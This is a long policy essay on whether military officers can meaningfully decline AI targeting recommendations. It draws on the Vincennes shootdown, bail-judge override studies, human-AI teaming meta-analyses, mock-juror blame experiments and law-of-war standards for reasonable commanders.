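An audit would give better evidence. Reviewers who did not know what the officer had decided would recheck a random sample of approved and declined recommendations, using intelligence that arrived later. Officers' review was useful if they had declined bad recommendations far more often than good ones, even at a low overall rate, but added nothing if they had declined both at about the same rate. The auditors could then compare quiet weeks with weeks when commanders were demanding more targets. If officers stopped catching bad recommendations in the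 busy weeks, while the system was no less accurate and the time for each case was unchanged, pressure from above would be the most likely cause. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that a long run of good recommendations had also made officers less willing to refuse. Declined strikes would be the hardest to assess, since nobody may ever learn who was in the building.

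## The case that declining is often the mistake

Making refusal easier also makes it easier to refuse good advice. Some writers think this is the greater danger once a system is more accurate than its users, because overrides then tend to replace a better judgment with a worse one.

Missed threats and false alarms can both kill, and the US Navy made both errors in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Revised rules of engagement then stressed that commanders could defend their ships without waiting to be shot at. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Writers on automation still use the Vincennes as an example of a crew that ignored a machine that was correct.

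### What Aegis showed about Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. The plane flew towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and showed the crew the tracks and other sensor data. About seven minutes after takeoff, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at the airliner.

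Kahn and colleagues repeat the usual summary that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected the result. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* told an early version of this story when parts of the official findings leaked. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes and the testimony differed on almost every important point.

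| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's report afterwards |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots in the ship's report afterwards |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, a military signal, as well as Mode III |
| Identity | No aircraft type | F-14 fighter |

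The false identification began with a device that reads transponder signals. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept listening for signals near the airport while the plane flew on, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

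Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. One operator, convinced he was watching an F-14, called out a falling altitude whenever the voice circuit was free. Fogarty suggested that the operator had confused altitude with range, or had read out only the range and others had taken it for altitude. Rogers's main air-warfare adviser passed the reports on, although his own display would have shown the plane climbing. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude.

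The usual summary is therefore only partly right. The Aegis data were accurate, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on them alone. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". An operator had labelled the plane "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast, before the F-14 report. The Mode III signal did not prove that the plane was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. The crew failed to check accurate data that were available to them, but they did not reject a recommendation to hold fire, because Aegis never gave one.

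Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it had settled the decision.

Rogers did decline one recommendation, but it came from a person, his air-warfare adviser, who asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. By the time the plane was about ten miles away, he had received the false reports that it was descending. Meanwhile, two sailors on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, recognised the plane as a regular commercial flight, and the frigate's captain judged it no threat. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The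 case strongly supports checking the instruments but only weakly supports letting a machine overrule people.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Better evidence on overrides comes from American courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used details such as age and criminal record to score the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

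A judge may override the algorithm because he or she is stricter than its designers, which is a difference of policy and not necessarily an error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what share of those released would have missed court or been arrested again had the algorithm chosen the 80%, and subtracted that from the judge's share. A positive result means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

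The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if free, but they could estimate it from the results of lenient judges, because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift.

A study of pretrial release decisions found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random, although the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The judges too often detained the wrong people, since 15.9% of the defendants they released missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everyone.

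The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of facts it did not take into account. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. Neither the judges' years of experience nor how often they overrode the algorithm predicted who would do well.

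Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode test-based recommendations hired worse employees. Many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### Experiments on people working with AI

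The largest syntheses cover many more tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, within this average, human-AI combinations gained 0.46 where the human was better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. When a person can only accept or reject a machine's answer, the pair can do worse than the machine only if the rejections do more harm than good. The losses therefore support the case against easy refusal, though the gains suggest that people can also make good use of a weaker adviser.

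The result depends somewhat on which experiments are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss returned in newer work. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and they varied a great deal. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this is a correlation.

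People also lose accuracy by following bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. The West Point cadets' apparent rejection of correct advice is weak evidence for either side, since most of them had probably agreed with the advice already.

### The officer as a monitor

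Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in a piece for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one must judge it by its movements, the timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that engineers can build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model by arguing that a tired operator with seconds to decide may cope with novelty even worse.

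Any system that catches more dangerous vans will also flag more harmless ones. Santoro wants political and military leaders to set that balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement. Officers would then act as "vigilant monitors of system performance". They would look for strange outputs or patterns of engagement that drift from what the designers expected, and step in when the system as a whole is failing. Responsibility for errors would extend to the people who designed, bought and tested the system.

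A second argument is that a good plan can look wrong to experts. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, recalls a move by Google DeepMind's Go program in 2016 that experts first thought was bad. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and it won the game. Simpson expects military systems to produce similar plans. A commander who rejects one can defend the choice by ordinary professional standards, but may give up a decisive advantage.

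If these arguments are right, overrides of individual recommendations should be rare, and a force might discourage them. It could require written reasons or a superior's approval, as Allegheny County does, or review every override afterwards. Santoro does not propose such measures, but they would be a natural way to stop officers from second-guessing a system that performs better than they do.

### Whether costly overrides would help

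Judges facing competitive elections provide some evidence of what happens when overriding an algorithm becomes riskier for the person who does it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make the decisions noticeably better. An election is a crude penalty, though, and probably punishes leniency more than inaccuracy.

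A penalty on every override also punishes the people who override well. The better judges departed from the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, so such a penalty could suppress useful corrections along with errors. A headquarters also couldn't easily exempt its best officers. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers found most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rank them reliably.

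Santoro's argument is strongest when the officer has no information the machine lacks. But if a patrol has just radioed that the targeted van is carrying wounded civilians, requiring the officer to find a superior before stopping the strike would delay the correction that human review is supposed to provide.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare, severe errors. When the bail researchers weighted offences by their social cost, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But the researchers used the lowest available cost within each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault. That was a cautious way to estimate the benefits of automation, but it means the test cannot show whether judges were better at preventing the worst outcomes. A targeting system could likewise judge thousands of vehicles more accurately than officers and still make a mistake that destroys a school.

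Monitoring a system's overall performance might not catch that mistake. An outdated entry for a single building, like the one apparently behind the strike in Minab, need not produce any unusual pattern. Aegis was working exceptionally well on the Vincennes, so someone watching only for a system failure would have had no reason to intervene. Checking one aircraft's altitude could have given them reason to warn the captain.

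Most of these studies also examine decisions that researchers can later check. They can see, for example, whether a released defendant returned to court. Even so, the bail researchers needed cases to be randomly assigned to judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done. Without random assignment, they calculated, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Armed forces do not assign strikes to commanders at random, and often cannot find out afterwards whether a decision was right. If a force wants to penalise overrides on the grounds that its system is more accurate, it first has to show this for the kinds of target in question.

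Simpson's example has the same difficulty. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the experts soon learned that the strange move had worked. A commander given a strange plan does not know whether it is brilliant or a malfunction. The program also ranked a 90% chance of a narrow win above an 89% chance of a large one, because its designers had built it to maximise the chance of winning. A military AI with a similarly simple goal could propose a plan that works but loses far more lives than the commander would accept. The commander would be rejecting that plan because of its aims, so the accuracy of the forecast would not settle whether the rejection was right.

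The case for making overrides difficult is also stronger for some recommendations than for others. If a system warns that an aircraft is climbing and may be civilian, requiring an officer to consult someone before firing could prevent another Iran Air 655. Requiring the same consultation before an officer can stop a strike on a parked vehicle would make a wrongful killing more likely, often to avoid a delay that the force could tolerate. Air defence is a harder case, because a ship that waits too long for confirmation may be hit by missiles, as the Stark was.

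## Whether declining is blamed more than following

An officer who doubts a recommendation has to think about the people on the ground, and probably also about his or her own position if the decision turns out badly. Blame asymmetry is a difference between the blame for wrongly declining a recommendation and the blame for wrongly following one. People who see the veto as mainly formal tend to assume that declining brings the officer more blame. Hardly anyone has tested this on soldiers. The best experiments concern doctors and only partly support the assumption.

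### The four outcomes

A recommendation to strike can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow or decline it. The last column of the table shows where critics of the formal veto would expect the blame to fall.

| Officer | Machine | Result | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Right | The strike hits a real threat | None |
| Follows | Wrong | The strike kills civilians or friendly troops | Spread over the approver, the analysts, and the people who built and bought the system |
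| Declines | Right | The threat survives and may kill | Mostly on the officer who declined |
| Declines | Wrong | A wrongful strike never happens | None, and usually no credit either |

When an officer follows a wrong recommendation, other people have usually made mistakes too. Critics blamed AI within days of the Minab school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) then reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* holds that "commanders, analysts and technicians" must answer for it. With so many possible culprits, the approver's share of the blame may be small. But an officer who declines a correct recommendation has nobody to share the blame with, because everyone else did their job.

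Writers disagree about how much blame an approver bears for following a bad recommendation. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care. Like Green, *Who is controlling whom?* warns instead that humans become "moral scapegoats" for the machine's mistakes. The scholar Madeleine Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the researchers remove the AI from the list of parties the jurors can blame. A military inquiry resembles the second condition because it cannot discipline software.

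These fears have opposite effects on refusal. An approver who expects to be made the scapegoat for a bad strike has a strong reason to decline a doubtful one. Critics who say both that approvers are scapegoats and that fear of blame deters them from refusing must therefore believe that approvers are blamed even more for a wrong refusal.

### When a self-protective officer declines

Simple arithmetic shows how much the balance of blame matters. Let *a* be the blame for following a wrong recommendation and *b* the blame for declining a right one. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong in the case at hand, and suppose that correct decisions attract no blame. Following then carries an expected blame of *p* × *a*, and declining carries (1 − *p*) × *b*. An officer who cares only about blame declines when the second figure is smaller:

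(1 − *p*) × *b* < *p* × *a*, which is the same as *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The same formula gives the right decision if harm replaces blame. Suppose a wrong strike does nine times the harm of a wrong refusal. Declining is then right whenever *p* is above 1/(9 + 1), or 0.10. If the officer's superiors blame a wrong refusal four times as heavily as a wrong strike, a self-protective officer declines only when *p* is above 4/(1 + 4), or 0.80. Whenever the chance of error lies between 0.10 and 0.80, that officer approves a strike that should not go ahead.

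If an officer receives 100 recommendations that each have a 30% chance of being wrong, approving them all produces about 30 wrongful strikes, and declining them all produces about 70 missed strikes. If a missed strike counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as nine, approving them all causes about 270 units of harm and declining them all about 70. But the officer receives about 30 units of blame for approving them all and 280 for declining them all.

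Blaming both errors equally would not be enough to correct this. A self-protective officer would then decline only when the probability that the strike was wrongful exceeded 0.50, which is far too high a threshold when a wrongful strike does nine times the harm of wrongly declining. Superiors would have to blame a wrongful strike nine times as heavily for the officer to make the right decision out of self-protection.

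The appropriate threshold changes when the machine recommends holding fire, because declining then means shooting. On the same estimate of harm, an officer should overrule a recommendation to hold fire only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.90. A command that blames wrong refusals four times as heavily as wrong compliance would set the officer's threshold at 0.80, which is close to 0.90. A blame ratio that is badly wrong for recommendations to strike can therefore be nearly right for recommendations to wait.

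The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, has published a scenario that shows where a real case might fall. A commander receives a target from a coalition partner's system at 2:47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94 and ninety seconds to decide. If that score were an accurate probability, *p* would be 0.06 and the commander should approve. But the commander might then learn that the model was recently updated and that nobody can say where its training data came from, and raise the estimate of *p* to 0.30. At that point the commander should decline, but a self-protective one would still approve.

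Most officers do not want to kill civilians, even if an inquiry would not blame them. An officer who added the harm and the blame in this example would get a total of ten for a wrongful strike and five for a missed one, and would decline when the probability that the strike was wrongful exceeded 0.33. The formula also treats a delay as a refusal, although a short delay may resolve the doubt and attract little blame of either kind.

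### Mock jurors and doctors who overruled an AI

Medicine offers the best measurements of *a* and *b*, because researchers can ask the public to judge an imaginary malpractice case. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and kept 1,356 after comprehension checks. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with help from an AI that recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

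A doctor who accepted the advice had therefore followed an AI that was wrong, and one who rejected it had overruled an AI that was right. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

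| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

The gap between the top two rows overstates the penalty for overruling the AI, because a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual one. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is fairer. The Americans in 2020 rated doctors who gave the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it. The difference was 1.22 points, and it was the same for the unusual dose. The AI's support raised a doctor's score more than keeping to standard care did, which added 0.68.

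By 2023 the value of the AI's support among Americans had fallen to 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern had survived, but the penalty for overruling the AI was about a third of its earlier size. Public attitudes to AI may have changed. The researchers had also asked the question somewhat differently, telling participants to imagine themselves as jurors and consider what "reasonably careful medical practitioners" might have done. The German adults even rated rejecting an unusual recommendation slightly higher than accepting it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

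Doctors who judge other doctors resemble officers who judge other officers more closely than the public does. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors at German academic hospitals, who rated colleagues more leniently than the public did. They still rated a doctor who accepted standard advice higher (6.03) than one who rejected it (5.31), though they considered the rejection fairly reasonable.

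Bernstein and colleagues tested a situation that looks more like a missed threat. More than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had overlooked bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

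The patient suffered the same harm each time, so these percentages offer a rough measure of blame. If *a* is 50 and *b* is about 75, the threshold is 0.60, compared with 0.50 if jurors had treated the two errors alike. This asymmetry is much smaller than the four-to-one ratio used above. Bernstein and colleagues also found that when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein said such figures also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI.

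A follow-up study suggests that people blame a doctor less for disagreeing with an AI if the doctor was visibly careful. Penn State announced the study in March 2026. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled an AI that correctly detected a brain bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault when he or she had read the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had read it twice. The lower figure is close to the 50% who found radiologists at fault in the earlier experiment when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. An officer who can show that he or she checked the evidence twice might also be blamed less, if there was time to do so.

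None of these experiments included a human colleague who gave the same advice as the machine, so the results may only show that jurors dislike doctors who ignore a correct second opinion, whatever its source. Tobia and colleagues also point out that their participants heard no expert witnesses, and that the study measures liability only after harm has occurred. For armed forces, the most important difference is who the victims are. The medical studies held the victim and the injury constant, while a wrongful strike usually kills foreign civilians and a missed threat often kills people on the officer's own side. A military inquiry could easily treat one more seriously than the other.

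### Military vignettes and omission bias

Very few experiments on blame use military cases, even in 2025 and 2026. Kahn and colleagues note that there is almost no behavioural research on automation bias in military settings, and there is even less on blame. The experiments on Israeli personnel measured trust and willingness to strike. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* put cadets in the role of drone operators, but measured their choices and sense of control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* asks people in the United States, Japan and Germany whom they hold responsible for a war crime, but an autonomous weapon commits it, so no officer approves or declines a recommendation.

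In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 changed their answers, and 28 of those changed again when it gave the opposite advice. Robots and humans had about the same influence. However, nobody judged the cadets for their choices, so the study did not test whether they would have faced any consequences for departing from the advice.

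One military experiment, described in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, measured blame for a drone pilot's decision. The pilot either launched a strike on terrorists, risking a child's life, or cancelled it, risking a terrorist attack. Participants held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but assigned similar blame for either choice when an autonomous drone or an AI agent made the decision. This fits the idea that holding fire is the riskier option for an officer. However, the pilot had no machine recommendation to follow or decline, so the experiment only compares blame for launching and cancelling a strike.

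Other research suggests the opposite. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews experiments in which someone can sacrifice one person to save four. In some of them, participants blamed humans considerably more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost equally for both. Another study found no such difference. If omission bias carried over to targeting, an officer who let a threat escape would be blamed less than one who killed civilians, so officers who wanted to protect themselves would have more reason to hold fire.

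Differences in what people think the decision-maker's job is may explain the conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether a person was obliged to prevent it and able to do so. Unlike a bystander at a railway switch, an officer responsible for protecting a convoy has a particular duty to intervene, and a correct recommendation on the screen is evidence that the officer could have prevented the attack. Omission bias is therefore probably weaker for officers than for bystanders, though this still needs testing.

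When a military AI recommends a strike, it is hard to predict whether an officer would be blamed more for wrongly following the advice or for wrongly declining it. The officer who follows it commits the harmful act but does so on advice, while the one who declines only fails to act but goes against advice. Blame is easier to predict when the AI recommends holding fire. An officer who shoots despite a correct warning has both caused the harm directly and ignored the advice, so people would probably blame that officer more than one who obeyed a mistaken warning.

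### Defensive decision-making

A defensive decision is one in which a person chooses the option that will be easiest to defend over one they believe is better. A doctor may order a scan that the patient probably does not need because nobody will criticise the doctor for it. The elected judges who became stricter with high-risk defendants just before a vote may have been doing something similar.

The psychiatrists and other physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about both following an AI tool and disagreeing with it. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about what would happen if a tool flagged a patient as a suicide risk and their own assessment disagreed. "How do we defend that in court if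 something goes wrong?" one asked. Officers face liability in a different form, and a small set of interviews cannot show how often such fears change a decision.

Officers who decide defensively sometimes have reason to reject the machine's recommendation. In a headquarters that has just had a scandal over civilian deaths, the safest course for an officer may be to reject any target about which there is the slightest doubt. After a deadly ambush by fighters whom someone had declined to strike, the safest course may be to approve every target. Sending the case to a superior is often safer than either, but if everyone in a headquarters does this, superiors will receive many cases that a junior officer could have decided well.

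Blame can influence officers even if they don't consciously weigh it. Tacconelli and colleagues think that doctors seldom track legal risk case by case, but that it still affects them through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' rules. In an armed force, a commander's guidance or the habits of a targeting cell could have the same effect. An officer who has learned from colleagues that questioning the system leads to trouble may start to find its proposals convincing, which would look much like automation bias to an observer.

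### Which errors come to light

Superiors can blame an officer only for errors they hear about. Let *q* be the chance that they learn of a wrongful strike and *r* the chance that they learn of a missed threat. The self-protective officer then declines only when *p* is above *rb* / (*qa* + *rb*).

Suppose a force assigns blame in proportion to harm, so that *a* is nine and *b* is one. If every error came to light, the officer's threshold for declining would be 0.10, as it should be. If every missed threat came to light but only one wrongful strike in ten did, the threshold would rise to 1/(0.9 + 1), or about 0.53. Officers could therefore have an incentive to approve bad strikes even under fair rules.

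Wrongful strikes may often stay hidden. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* notes that official reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths from US drone attacks, while independent estimates reach the low thousands. The gap does not directly measure *q*, because the counts may define civilians differently and a death can be public without anyone examining who approved the strike. Still, officers probably faced little official criticism for many of the unacknowledged deaths.

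The Minab strike drew worldwide attention because so many of the dead were children, yet the inquiry has been slow. A strike on one misidentified man in a car leaves far less to investigate. RUSI suspects that deep cuts to US bodies responsible for reducing civilian harm made the mistake at Minab more likely. The cuts probably also make it less likely that anyone will investigate future mistakes.

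A spared target that later attacks is easier to notice, since the officer's own side counts its dead. But someone still has to connect the attack to the earlier decision. If fighters leave a building and fire rockets from another village a week later, that connection may never be made. A system that stores every recommendation makes the link easier to find, because an investigator can search the log for the building and see who declined to strike it. No one learns that an officer was right to decline unless someone goes back to check what was in the building.

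When a machine's mistake does become public, the reaction can be severe. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, where a single accident led Uber to shut down its programme, and expects people to view civilian deaths caused by automation differently from those caused by humans. A well-publicised AI strike on civilians could therefore greatly increase the blame for following a recommendation. But that consequence fell on Uber as a company, and it is unclear how much of a similar backlash would reach the individual officer who approved a strike.

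The article in The Cove proposes that units keep a review record of strikes based on AI recommendations, including the model, its confidence score, the checks that staff made and any doubts about the training data. This would make wrongful strikes easier to detect and so give officers more reason to decline doubtful ones. But the record would cover only strikes, so an officer who had correctly refused one would have no record of that to cite if a later refusal went wrong.

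### What would settle the question

An experiment could directly measure whether declining is blamed more than following if the participants were serving officers who write evaluations or sit on inquiries. Each would read one case in which an approver followed or declined a recommendation to strike or to hold fire, and would learn whether the recommendation had been right. They would then say whether they would discipline the approver and how they would grade the approver's performance.

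The researchers would need to keep the number of deaths the same in some cases, since otherwise more blame might just reflect more harm. They should also vary whether the dead were civilians or the officer's own troops. In half the cases, the advice would come from a human staff officer, to show whether people punish departures from a machine in particular or from any adviser. Some participants would learn the adviser's error rate, which made a clear difference to Bernstein's jurors.

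People judging imaginary cases may be more lenient than a real inquiry with a general waiting for the result. A force could check their answers against its own records by taking a random sample of approved and declined recommendations, working out which had been wrong, and tracking what happened to the officers involved. The sample would include errors nobody had investigated, which a study of disciplinary files would miss, but it would require a log of refusals. The repository of failures and near misses in the Senate's draft defense bill might supply some of the cases if officers had to report strikes they had stopped.

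Officers act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would get. Researchers could survey officers anonymously about how their superiors would treat wrongly refusing a recommendation and wrongly following one, then compare the answers with the records. If officers expected four times as much blame for wrong refusals but inquiries had treated both errors alike, publishing the inquiries' findings might change behaviour. If the officers were right, they would have little reason to refuse more often until their superiors judged refusals differently.

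## What the law asks of an officer who declines

Some of the blame officers expect is legal. An officer who declines a recommendation may have to answer under two bodies of law. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits whom and what armed forces may attack. Military discipline, which each country sets for its own forces, punishes people who disobey orders or neglect their duty. An officer who calls off a strike runs little risk under the law of war but may be punished under military discipline. Roughly the reverse is true for an officer who shoots after the machine has recommended holding fire.

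### The reasonable commander

Under the law of war, courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available at the time. The usual starting point is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army was in Lapland when Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944. As his troops retreated into the Norwegian province of Finnmark, he expected Soviet forces to follow by land and sea, so he removed the population and destroyed houses, roads and ports. The Soviet pursuit was much weaker than he expected.

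An American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction Rendulic ordered might have been unnecessary, but said it had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". It acquitted him on that charge. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so Rendulic had few ways to check his fears. The ruling is a weaker precedent for strikes on people than its fame suggests, because his mistake destroyed property and the tribunal mainly asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment".

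A later court required more than honesty. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994, and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him over the shelling and sniping of civilians. Under the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), an attack is disproportionate if "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, would have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. A sincere commander who ignored an available report can fail that test. In one of the shelling incidents, half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because of the civilian harm that could be expected when it was planned.

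The ICTY also required more than negligence to convict someone of attacking civilians. Prosecutors had to show that the person acted "wilfully", which includes recklessness. Where a victim's status was in doubt, they had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

The rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The article also requires them to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.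 The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law that binds every state.

### What counts as available information

Rendulic had to rely on scouts and reports. An officer with an AI decision support system sees what the software has already selected, perhaps one building out of several hundred, shown with a label and a confidence score. The officer's legal position depends partly on whether "available" information means only what appeared on the screen.

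The Nuremberg judgment that acquitted Rendulic over Finnmark suggests that a commander can be held responsible for more than he actually knew. Another defendant, Wilhelm List, had received reports of troops killing thousands of innocent people in the territory he commanded. The tribunal held that a commanding general cannot plead ignorance of reports sent to his headquarters, and must ask for more "where inadequacy appears on their face". Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats people as knowing what they had a duty to find out. The Case Matrix Network, which helps lawyers work on war crimes cases, lists a commander's failure to obtain information, when he had the means to do so, as relevant evidence.

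List had months to read his reports, which concerned crimes by forces on his own side. Courts could not expect the same of an approver with ninety seconds to judge a target. Still, the idea of a visibly inadequate report applies fairly well to target entries. If an entry has no date for its satellite image, an officer with an hour to spare should ask for one. An officer who sees a recent but false date has no such reason to ask.

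The information available to an officer probably includes whatever he or she can open or request in the time there is, and anything he or she knows about the system, for example from a notice that engineers have just changed the model. It probably does not include a photograph in another agency's archive that nobody has linked to the target. But an armed force can be at fault even when the approving officer is not.

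The Minab school strike may be an example. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the school had its own public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls, and that satellite images showed its conversion to civilian use. It argues that the duty to verify requires reasonably current data, especially for a fixed building that was easy to observe. Targeting officers, lawyers and the commander all shared that duty. But a lawyer who reviewed the strike using the old military label would not have discovered the mistake, and a careful approver might not have either.

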